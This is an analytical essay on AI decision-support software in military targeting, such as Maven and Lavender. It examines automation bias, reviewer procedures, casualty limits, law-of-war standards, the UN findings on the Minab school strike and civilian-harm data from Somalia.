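A force can ask reviewers to judge a site before they see the machine's answer. In the opening example, this would cut the share of the program's errors that a reviewer misses from 60% to 20%. The work takes much longer, because she can't use the label to shorten it. If a full judgement takes 20 minutes and confirming a label takes 5, then 100 sites take about 33 hours instead of 8. CSIS describes the reverse order in Maven, where users validate labels that the software has already put on images.

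The evidence for having people judge before they see advice is indirect. Participants in both the West Point experiment and the simulated drone strikes answered before they received advice, so neither can show whether that order helps. In the drone experiments, most participants dropped their first answer when the advice disagreed with it, usually for no good reason. Recording the first answer and sending disagreements to a third person would at least keep a correct objection from being lost. A force with little time could reserve this procedure for sites in populated areas.

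Independent sources can catch errors that extra reviewers miss when they all rely on the same information. The evidence for this is strong, though it comes from accidents rather than trials. At Belgrade and Minab, several reviews failed because they used the same outdated records. Albergotti writes that without comparing current satellite photographs with older ones, reviewers at Minab would have had little reason to doubt the target. A new photograph or a second informant may take hours or days to obtain, and sometimes requires an aircraft that is also needed for other missions. Comparing photographs also requires trained people. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field and said that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

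Reviewers can also search for facts that would rule a target out, such as a school at the address. Checking public maps and websites may take only a few minutes. This would probably have turned up such a fact at Minab, though we can't tell from one case how often these searches would succeed.

A search that finds no errors is weaker evidence than it seems that a nomination is correct. If 10% of nominations are wrong and a search exposes 40% of those errors, finding nothing lowers the chance that a nomination is wrong only from 10% to about 6% (0.06 / 0.96).

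### Helping people decide whom to believe

A confidence display takes a reviewer a few seconds to read and could help her decide which answers to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with several AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for a useless display and 1 for a perfect one. Each 0.1 increase in AUC raised the human-AI team's accuracy, relative to its better member, by about 2 percentage points.

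Calibration alone would not produce this gain. A program that reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if it is right 66% of the time, but users can't tell from that number which answers are wrong. Displaying confidence also helps little when the program has bad data. If the database lists a school as a naval facility, a program that relies on it may report high confidence.

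Explanations take longer to read, and the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but they report this only in comparison with people working alone, and other features of those experiments may explain it. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made soldiers less averse to the system's advice, which helps only when the advice is good. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A short note of where a label came from and when an analyst entered it may be more useful than a paragraph of reasons, because a reviewer can see at once that the label is ten years old.

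Training takes people away from their duties for days but adds no time to the work on each target. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations before using such a system. The best military evidence on training comes from the West Point cadets, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the cadets more discerning. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who repeatedly defer to a machine may lose the ability to assess a target without it, which is a reason to include regular practice without the software. Training can't help a reviewer identify a school that is missing from every file she receives.

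### Conditions of use, testing and logs

Commanders can also restrict where and when staff use a system. CSET recommends setting the time, place and context of use in advance. Maven's older image software did much worse in snow, so a rule against using it there would have prevented many errors. Camouflage is a similar problem. Matviyuk, a source quoted in an Air Force Times report on Ukrainian drone companies, says automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

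Such a limit requires no extra check, but people have to do the excluded work by hand, possibly when they are busiest. The software's poor results in snow are good evidence of where a limit should apply, but they don't show whether commanders will respect it under pressure.

A test of the software alone can't establish how well a team using it will do. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), guidance for US national security agencies, treats human-AI teaming separately from system performance. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so results from paid volunteers may not apply to intelligence analysts, and results from fresh analysts may not apply to tired ones.

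A useful test must involve the people who will operate the system, working at wartime speed, and compare the results of the operators alone, the software alone and both together. Without a result for the software alone, nobody can tell whether the operators added anything. The test may take weeks, and CSET wants units to repeat their certification regularly. That will be difficult if the Pentagon switches to each new model within a month of its release.

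Investigators need logs to find out which checks work, although logs don't improve the decision about the current target. A good log would record what the program proposed, what evidence the reviewer opened, how long she spent, her first answer, and any change to it. Software can collect most of this automatically. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping such logs and naming an individual who is accountable for each engagement.

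The American campaign in Somalia shows what happens without arrangements for catching errors. Maven's computer vision reportedly arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars that compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike.

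These figures can't show that AI caused the increase. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before, and the investigation lists this as one possible cause among others. The figures also don't support the claim that the software made strikes safer, and Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that it did. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't separate AI's effect from that of other causes.

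Someone also has to read the logs and act on them. Hudson (2026) objects in the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires the Pentagon to respond to grave civilian harm by pausing, commissioning an independent audit and accounting publicly for what happened.

### Palantir's re-checking tools

After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added to Maven some of the checks that staff had expected it to make already. According to Zee News, which relays a Bloomberg report, the software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify the target and flag inaccuracies that people may have missed. Bloomberg's source was one unnamed person, who said the tools had already identified some anomalies.

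Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, confirmed part of this account in an interview on 11 October, published in full as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* quotes him as saying that the company had built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". He also said that Bloomberg's reporting on Maven's role was wrong and that human error was the likely cause. Palantir has a commercial interest in the subject, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington.

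Judging the tools' performance from "some anomalies" would also require the number of wrong records they missed, the number of sound targets they flagged, and the number of targets commanders removed as a result. Nobody has published these numbers.

A second algorithm provides an independent check mainly when its data differ from the first algorithm's. If it reads only the same old database, it cannot detect a school that the database omits. Even with new images, two programs trained on the same labelled photographs may fail on the same buildings. A language model that checks another model's summary without the original reports cannot find what the summary left out.

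Using a different developer's model may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Vaccaro and colleagues had a second AI agent from a different model family audit their pipeline, and the two usually agreed. They warn that the agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because models from different families may make similar errors.

Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 of the errors, leaving 20. A new tool catches 40 of the 100 before the reviewers start, but also flags 5% of the 900 sound targets. Staff need about 28 hours to resolve its 85 flags at 20 minutes each. If reviewers still catch 80% of the remaining 60 errors, they miss only 12. But if they assume the tool has already found the errors and catch only half of those that remain, they miss 30, compared with 20 without the tool.

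Sankar argued that AI makes safety checks more consistent, and said that one person can now do in four hours what took 50 people two weeks. A program has the advantage of not skipping steps through fatigue, but it will also repeat the same mistake on every similar target. A group of 50 is also more likely than one person to include someone who remembers that a target building has become a school.

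### What "a human in the loop" leaves out

Officials often defend these systems by saying that a human remains "in the loop". This means that a person reviews the machine's output before a strike, but it does not indicate how well she reviews it. The reviewer in the opening example is in the loop whether 2, 6 or 10 civilian sites stay on the list, and she would still be in the loop if she had only seconds for each target. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which concerns research rather than war, warns against keeping a human in the loop only "ceremonially". The reviewer may also have the legal duty to verify targets and still lack a current photograph.

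The share of wrong nominations she stops and the share of sound ones she rejects would together describe her performance much better. Both are necessary because a reviewer who rejected everything would stop every error. In war, the true status of a target often remains unknown, but a force can measure both rates in exercises by mixing files it knows to be wrong with sound ones. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

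The exercise has to include enough planted errors. A reviewer who catches only 74% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching all of 10 planted ones. With 60, even a reviewer who catches 95% has only about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The errors also have to vary in kind. If every one is a mismatched coordinate, a reviewer could pass without ever questioning a building that all the databases wrongly list as a naval base.

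## Command rules, legal standards and the record of civilian harm

When a reviewer doubts a target, what she should do depends on her commanders. They decide how sure she has to be, how many bystanders a strike may kill, who can approve it and how many targets her section must deliver. Together, these orders largely determine the error rate, though they rarely mention one.

### How a headquarters sets the errors it will accept

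A quota can lower the decision threshold without anyone announcing the change. Suppose analysts have 30 candidate targets that they are 95% sure of, 40 that they are 80% sure of and 100 that they are 60% sure of (invented figures), and their confidence is well calibrated. If they pass on only the first group, they can expect 1.5 mistakes. If their commander wants 100 targets that day, they have to add the whole second group and 30 from the third, and the expected number of mistakes rises to 21.5. One of the officers who described Lavender said that thresholds fell on days without enough targets.

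Armed forces set explicit limits on expected civilian deaths. A non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) is the number above which an officer cannot approve a strike on his own authority. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all. The rule may still have discouraged commanders from proposing other strikes, which would not appear in a count of approvals.

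According to +972's sources, the Israeli military in Gaza at first allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant marked by Lavender. The sources said it accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for each of a few senior commanders targeted. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed but that its forces obeyed the law.

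Such a limit allows a strike expected to kill 15 bystanders. If the identification is 90% likely to be right, the loss formula for targeting decisions favors that strike only if leaving the militant alive would be worse than about 17 civilian deaths. A loss that large is hard to reconcile with the officer's description of junior militants as "garbage targets".

A limit on expected deaths per strike also does not limit total deaths. If the limit is 5 and the average strike is expected to kill 2 people, 20 strikes a day would be expected to kill 40 people and 200 strikes 400, even if no strike exceeds the limit. Software that supplies more targets can therefore raise the death toll while every officer follows the rules. Israel reportedly set a daily limit on 8 October, allowing its strikes to endanger 500 civilians a day, and dropped it two days later.

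Officers compare the limit with an estimate, which may also come from software. One of +972's sources described a program that reduced each home's usual number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, the program counted a house of ten people as holding five. Families tend to leave together, so most such houses hold ten people or nobody, though five could be right on average. Aircraft struck when officers believed that the wanted man was at home. His family was then more likely than most to be there too, so the estimates would have been too low for the houses that Israel bombed.

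Staffing has a similar effect. When the Pentagon cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, specialists could examine fewer targets, and nobody had to state in writing that more mistakes were acceptable.

Procedures also determine which sites the software checks. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look again at fixed targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they request a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images, so the software examines only sites that a person already doubts. At Minab, the old file gave nobody a reason for doubt, and it is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison. Running it on every site first would take more computing time but would not depend on a tired reviewer noticing a change such as a new wall.

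### What the law asks of a commander

The law of war allows commanders to act on incomplete information but sets rules for how they must deal with it. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, but many of its rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. If the doubt is about a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume that it has no military use. The protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it, Britain declared that the presumption applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment and does not override a commander's duty to protect her troops. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in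 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

These presumptions help only if someone has a doubt. An officer who reads "naval facility" in an official database has no obvious reason to doubt it, so the duty to verify matters more in such cases. The protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. States usually take "feasible" to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the United States apparently had not taken all feasible precautions at Minab.

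A rough calculation supports that view. A search of public maps and websites would probably have turned up the school. If each search takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 14 people, which is a small effort for a command about to start a war.

Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. An American tribunal in Nuremberg applied an early version of this test in 1948 to General Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him at the time. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available",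 could have expected.

That test comes close to Simon's procedural rationality, since it requires appropriate deliberation rather than the best possible choice. It excuses a commander for what she could not have known, but not for setting aside information she had, such as an alert that records need checking before use.

### Whether decision support erodes that judgment

Legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that governments are wrong to treat these systems as harmless just because a person makes the final decision. They find that in Israel's reported practice since October 2023, such systems were involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Many legally important steps therefore happen before a commander reviews a proposed target. Speed, system errors and cognitive bias also make the commander less likely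 to correct the system's output.

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) applies the argument to the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. Dorsey sees the software as the next step in a longer trend towards quantification in war, of which the NCV is an earlier example. The legal test is whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive relative to the military advantage expected from striking the particular target. An officer who sees four expected deaths displayed beside a limit of five may mistake that comparison for the legal judgment, but four deaths are excessive if the target has little military value.

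If nearly every officer relies on the software, a court asking what a reasonable commander would have done may come to treat that reliance as normal, even when the software is poor.

Defenders of existing law reply that its duties bind whoever orders the strike, whatever tools that person used. They argue that an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds without seeing any evidence has not made reasonable use of the information available, and that no new treaty is needed to establish this. They add that better information can help commanders comply. Dorsey accepts that an AI-DSS can sometimes protect civilians, and cites a 2022 study on the subject by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses. The technology may also expand the duty of precaution, because once a program can compare a whole target list with public maps in an hour, a commander will find it hard to claim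 that the comparison was not feasible.

The reply is right about what the law requires, but that requirement is hard to enforce. A court can apply the reasonable-commander test only if it knows what the commander saw. If the reports she receives don't mark which findings came from an algorithm, as was reportedly the case for senior Israeli commanders, a court cannot later judge whether she was reasonable to rely on it.

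Evidence is mixed for Dorsey and Bo's claim that AI decision support erodes people's judgment. The Israeli soldiers in the replica experiment were wary of the software, but some units in Gaza, under pressure for more targets, reportedly approved its nominations almost automatically. The erosion therefore looks more like a result of how commanders use the software than an unavoidable effect of it.

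Criminal responsibility is also harder to assign when many people contribute to a decision. At Minab, one person labelled the site, others reviewed the record, a program put the site on a list and a commander approved it. Each person may have acted reasonably on the information they received. The state is responsible for the combined result, but a criminal court can convict only if it finds that a particular person had a guilty state of mind.

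### The UN findings on Minab

In September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran addressed the state of mind behind the Minab strike. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022, and the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it.

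The finding covers two strikes on 28 February, at Minab and Lamerd. Voice of America reports that the UN mission counted 157 dead at Minab, including 123 children. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describes missiles releasing clouds of tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 civilians. Centcom has denied striking Lamerd that day.

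The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and so rejected the possibility that a missile aimed at the neighbouring base had gone astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. That wording is accurate but easy to misread, because someone who mistakes a school for a naval facility can intend to hit the building without intending to hit a school. The mission named the crime as an indiscriminate attack, not a deliberate attack on civilians. President Trump's statement in June that nobody had deliberately attacked the girls' school could therefore be true even if the mission is right.

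Whether the strike was a war crime depends largely on whether commanders were reckless or only negligent. A negligent commander fails to notice a risk he should have noticed, while a reckless one notices it and goes ahead without good reason. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, the mission found that the strike was openly reckless, not merely negligent, and was carried out with awareness of the risk to civilians. CNN's report that senior commanders overrode alerts about old data would, if true, support that finding. But those alerts did not single out the school, so they show only that commanders knew some records might be wrong. Some lawyers would require awareness of a more specific danger before calling the strike a war crime.

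"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a fairly low standard. Judges of the International Criminal Court use the same phrase when they issue an arrest warrant, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission had to work without American records. Voice of America reports that the US government did not answer the mission's requests in June for information and meetings.

American officials attacked the council more than the evidence. A White House spokeswoman accused it of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and that the United States had left the council. It also called the protection of civilians paramount and referred questions about operations to the Pentagon. A Pentagon official said the department's own investigation was continuing and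 that it would not comment on an outside organisation's report, according to NDTV's *US Strike On Iran School That Killed 150 May Be 'War Crime'*. In its non-binding 18-page report, the mission called on the United States to compensate the victims fully. Prosecutors could later use the report's evidence.

### Policy on automation bias

The Minab findings concern the duties of people who approve strikes, but most policy on military AI covers weapons that act without their approval. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Software such as Maven mostly falls outside the directive because it is not itself a weapon.

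A declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not binding, and it sets no minimum time for review and no test that a human-machine team must pass. The European Union's AI Act also mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

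Since then, American policy has moved faster on adoption than on safeguards. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status. Hudson reports that Maven had supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and he finds no rule requiring a pause after grave civilian harm. Training can reduce automation bias, as the 2023 declaration assumes, but a trained officer with too many files will still have to approve some she hasn't checked.

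International negotiators may not fill the gap soon. In November 2026, states meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny, summarising The Intercept, notes that such a treaty would not cover target-identification systems like Maven, because the working definition includes only systems that select a target and also strike it. A headquarters could therefore stay outside the treaty by having an officer press a button, even if she knew little about the target.

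### Somalia before and after Maven

Records of actual strikes might show whether the software helps or harms civilians. In an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. He takes that date from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which places the software at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed.

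| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. If strikes after 2017 had killed as many civilians on average as earlier ones, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

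The rise in harm per strike could also be chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) caused harm in the earlier period, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the later one. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The data are therefore good evidence that the number of strikes rose, but only weak evidence that each strike became more dangerous.

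#### Changed strike rules

The United States loosened its rules for Somalia in 2017, several months before Maven arrived. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above*, citing The New York Times, reports that the change let US Africa Command (Africom) strike anyone it deemed a member of the militant group al-Shabaab. Before, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack, and lower-ranking officers could approve one. Africom's commander, General Thomas Waldhauser, had asked for the change because it would give his forces more "flexibility".

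These changes could explain both the extra strikes and any rise in harm per strike. The timing supports this, because strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived, although Maven may have helped to sustain the increase. Africom announced about 15 strikes in 2016 and 35 in 2017, most of them before Maven arrived, then 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Shabibi's comparison understates the full change since 2016 because its "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules.

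The number of American strikes in Somalia seems to follow presidential policy much more closely than the availability of software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 attacks in President Trump's first term, 51 in the four years under President Biden and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three quarters under Biden, even though Maven spread through the American military during those years.

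Maven could still have contributed to civilian deaths by increasing the number of strikes, since its purposes include finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. Looser rules let commanders strike more people, and software may have helped to find them. If both were necessary, the deaths cannot be attributed to only one of them.

In 2018 a US drone strike killed a Somali woman and her young daughter. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon's investigation acknowledged both deaths but found that staff had followed standard procedures. If so, the organisation's procedures allowed the error, and following them more carefully would not have prevented it. No public record shows whether Maven played any part.

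#### The quality of the counts

Airwars compiles its figures from news reports, official statements and social media, so it can mistakenly attribute other forces' attacks to the United States. *Appendix A* (2023), prepared for the Promise Institute at UCLA, counted 329 likely US air strikes in Airwars' data, of which Africom had claimed 245. According to Hiiraan Online, leaving out unclaimed strikes would reward secrecy, since the United States has passed off covert strikes as the work of others, but including them may misrepresent the American campaign.

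Estimates of civilian deaths vary even more. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that the US military has confirmed or that Airwars considers fairly well supported. US forces have confirmed 5. Shabibi counts at least 104 deaths across his two periods, which cover only four years. That is more than Airwars' lower figure for the whole campaign, so his count probably includes incidents with weaker evidence. Weaker evidence matters less for comparing the two periods if it was equally weak in both, but journalists may have reported more deaths after 2017 because they were paying more attention.

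Shabibi's limited conclusion that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm still holds despite these doubts. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali data can neither confirm nor rule out that claim.

Manson's book also suggests why the military tried the software in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating it, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. The first models detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But an early system makes many mistakes, and the lower risk to military operations doesn't reduce the harm those mistakes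 can do to the people living there.

### Single strikes: Barisha in 2019 and Iraq in 2024

Shabibi also describes a case where Maven's role is unusually clear. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in northwestern Syria. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was driving home with two friends from an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm, and both friends died.

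The software may have made no classification error, since it reported a vehicle and there was one. The mistake, if Barakat's account is right, came when someone treated a vehicle near the raid as a threat. Greater sensitivity creates a problem here that an accuracy test would not show, because every extra detection requires another decision, and a commander in the middle of a raid has only seconds to make it. The men would probably have reached home if the software had not detected the vehicle, and they might have even with the detection if a rule had required some further sign of hostility.

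The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. The public did not know AI had been involved until Manson's book appeared in 2026.

In other cases, even the military may not know whether AI was used. On 2 February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Centcom official later told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find targets for those strikes. One strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student who was standing near a car. The Pentagon acknowledged his death but reportedly could not say whether its staff had used AI in that strike. If that is still so, the Pentagon cannot compare its AI-assisted strikes with the others, and outsiders could not do so even if it released its files.

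### Records that would allow a fair comparison

A fair comparison of civilian harm with and without AI needs strikes that are otherwise similar. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports a study, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 air operations. The study linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. It also found that attacks at night, when families are at home, caused the most casualties. If a force uses AI mostly at night or under looser rules, AI will look more dangerous than it is, and the reverse pattern would make it look safer.

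For each target, investigators would need to know:

- whether an analyst or a program first proposed it, and which version of the program;
- the log of its review, including the age of the evidence;
- the casualty limit, required certainty and approval level in force that day;
- the weapon, the hour, the surroundings and the expected number of civilian deaths;
- who died, according to an inquiry that used one standard of proof for every strike.

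The records must include targets that reviewers rejected. Otherwise a program that lists many schools as targets would look as safe as one that lists none, as long as reviewers rejected every school.

US Africa Command (Africom) accepts responsibility for a civilian death only if a preponderance of the evidence supports it, meaning that the command was more likely than not responsible. It confirmed strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025 but said that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths did not meet that standard. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* adds that the command did not say whether it had interviewed survivors or other witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there between 16 and 18 November but could not distinguish deaths caused by air strikes from those caused by ground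 fighting. According to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, the command no longer shares its casualty figures or its assessments of civilian harm.

Researchers would also need about 600 strikes with AI and 600 without to reliably detect a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20% to 14%. The four-year comparison in Somalia included only 217 strikes. The war with Iran had more than enough, but if Maven supported almost all of them, there are hardly any strikes without AI for comparison. Using strikes from an older war instead would bring back the problem of different rules, targets and weapons.

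The Pentagon could still learn something by introducing its next tool, software that re-checks intelligence, in stages. If it chose at random which headquarters received the software first and kept the rules the same everywhere, investigators could compare the errors of headquarters that had it with the errors of those still waiting. Some units would wait a few months. The test would also show whether reviewers who had the software began to check less themselves.

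## Do machine decision-makers change the character of bounded rationality or only its form?

Simon developed bounded rationality mainly to explain how people decide, but software now makes some of a headquarters' choices. A person still approves each strike, but if a program picks a few hundred sites from many thousands and nobody looks at the rest, the program has in practice rejected them.

Software changes only the form of bounded rationality if the same three limits (information, computation and time) still apply, but at different points. For example, a headquarters that once lacked analysts to watch drone video may now lack officers to review target nominations. Software changes the character of bounded rationality if it adds a new kind of limit or removes something that every earlier decision-maker had. If only the form changes, armed forces can keep existing safeguards, such as second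 opinions and standards of proof, and move or enlarge them. If the character changes, some of those safeguards may fail no matter how many people work on them.

### The case for a change of form

Simon's definition covers any agent with finite means, including the foraging animal he described and a route-planning computer. A program can compare far more weapon assignments than a tired planner can, but it still can't compare them all.

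In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a building holds rockets. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth. They argue that when machines make prediction easier, demand for judgment rises, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. If a program estimates an 80% chance of rockets and four likely civilian deaths, someone still has to decide whether destroying the rockets would justify those deaths.

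They see the same pattern in earlier technology. Engines and artillery mechanised action, digital networks automated data collection, and AI is now automating interpretation. Each step created new work for people elsewhere. Guided bombing required fewer aircraft than area bombing, but much larger staffs to work out where to aim.

This argument explains why judgment becomes more valuable, but it doesn't show that armies will supply more of it. US Central Command, for example, lost most of its civilian-harm team even though its software let it process more targets. Johnson also doubts that prediction and judgment stay separate in practice. Someone judged that Lavender's training data should label civil defence workers as "Hamas operative", and officers then received that judgment as part of a prediction.

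Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026) apply Simon's theory directly to these systems in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*. They coded 388 academic, military and institutional documents by theme, and they argue that AI "changes the architecture of boundedly rational decision-making". In their description, software filters the signals and ranks the options, and people validate the result instead of deliberating from the start. "Architecture" may suggest a deeper change than this description supports. Staff officers have long sorted reports and brought a commander two or three options, so the software takes over an existing role. The study's method also can't show how decisions changed, because it measures how often documents discuss a theme.

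#### War as a poor environment for AI

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, attributes the limits of AI to its environment rather than to the machine. Commercial AI depends on plentiful data, repeated training opportunities and stable rules, which peaceful institutions provide. War, by contrast, is rare, and the enemy tries to spoil the data. Simon's foraging animal likewise depended on a favourable environment.

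Lindsay's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. Programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and they could never test the system under realistic conditions. Other military software became reliable through repairs in the field, sometimes by programmers who flew out to ships by helicopter, but a missile attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for any repair.

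The war with Iran partly supports this argument. Palantir was able to add a check for outdated intelligence to Maven during the war, but only after the strike on the school in Minab. Lindsay joked that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away, and that claim is harder to maintain after an opening day with more than 1,000 targets struck. But the first day of a planned campaign is probably the part of a war that most resembles peacetime administration. Staff had spent decades compiling the list of fixed targets, so the software had plenty of records to work with, though some of them were wrong.

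#### Induction and abduction

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023) argue that machines have a different kind of limit than people do. In their account, machine learning is inductive and generalises from past cases, but command requires abduction, which means finding the explanation that best accounts for what one sees. A program that has learned from thousands of walled compounds can estimate how often they are military. An officer who sees painted walls and a football pitch might ask what would explain both, and think of a school.

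Hunter and Bowen hold that more data or computing power cannot turn one form of logic into the other. If they are right, giving such choices to software removes an ability that human commanders had, which would change the character of bounded rationality. Johnson makes a similar argument and adds that people facing a new situation use rules of thumb drawn from experience. He concedes that these often produce biases and blind spots, as they did among the observers in Kabul.

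### The same error in many decisions

Software can repeat one mistake across a whole target list. Goldfarb and Lindsay explain that if people can specify in advance what to do in each situation, a single judgment can apply to many cases. They expect this to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation.

Copying an error need not raise the average number of mistakes, but it makes the number much less predictable. Suppose a force checks n targets, each with a probability p of being wrongly approved, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two targets. The standard deviation of the number of errors, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is

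√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

A list of 1,000 targets, each with a 5% chance of error, contains 50 mistakes on average, however correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 7, so most lists contain between 36 and 64 mistakes. If one flaw determines every case (ρ = 1), 19 lists out of 20 contain no mistakes and the twentieth contains 1,000. Someone who inspects a few lists in that case could easily conclude that the system never fails.

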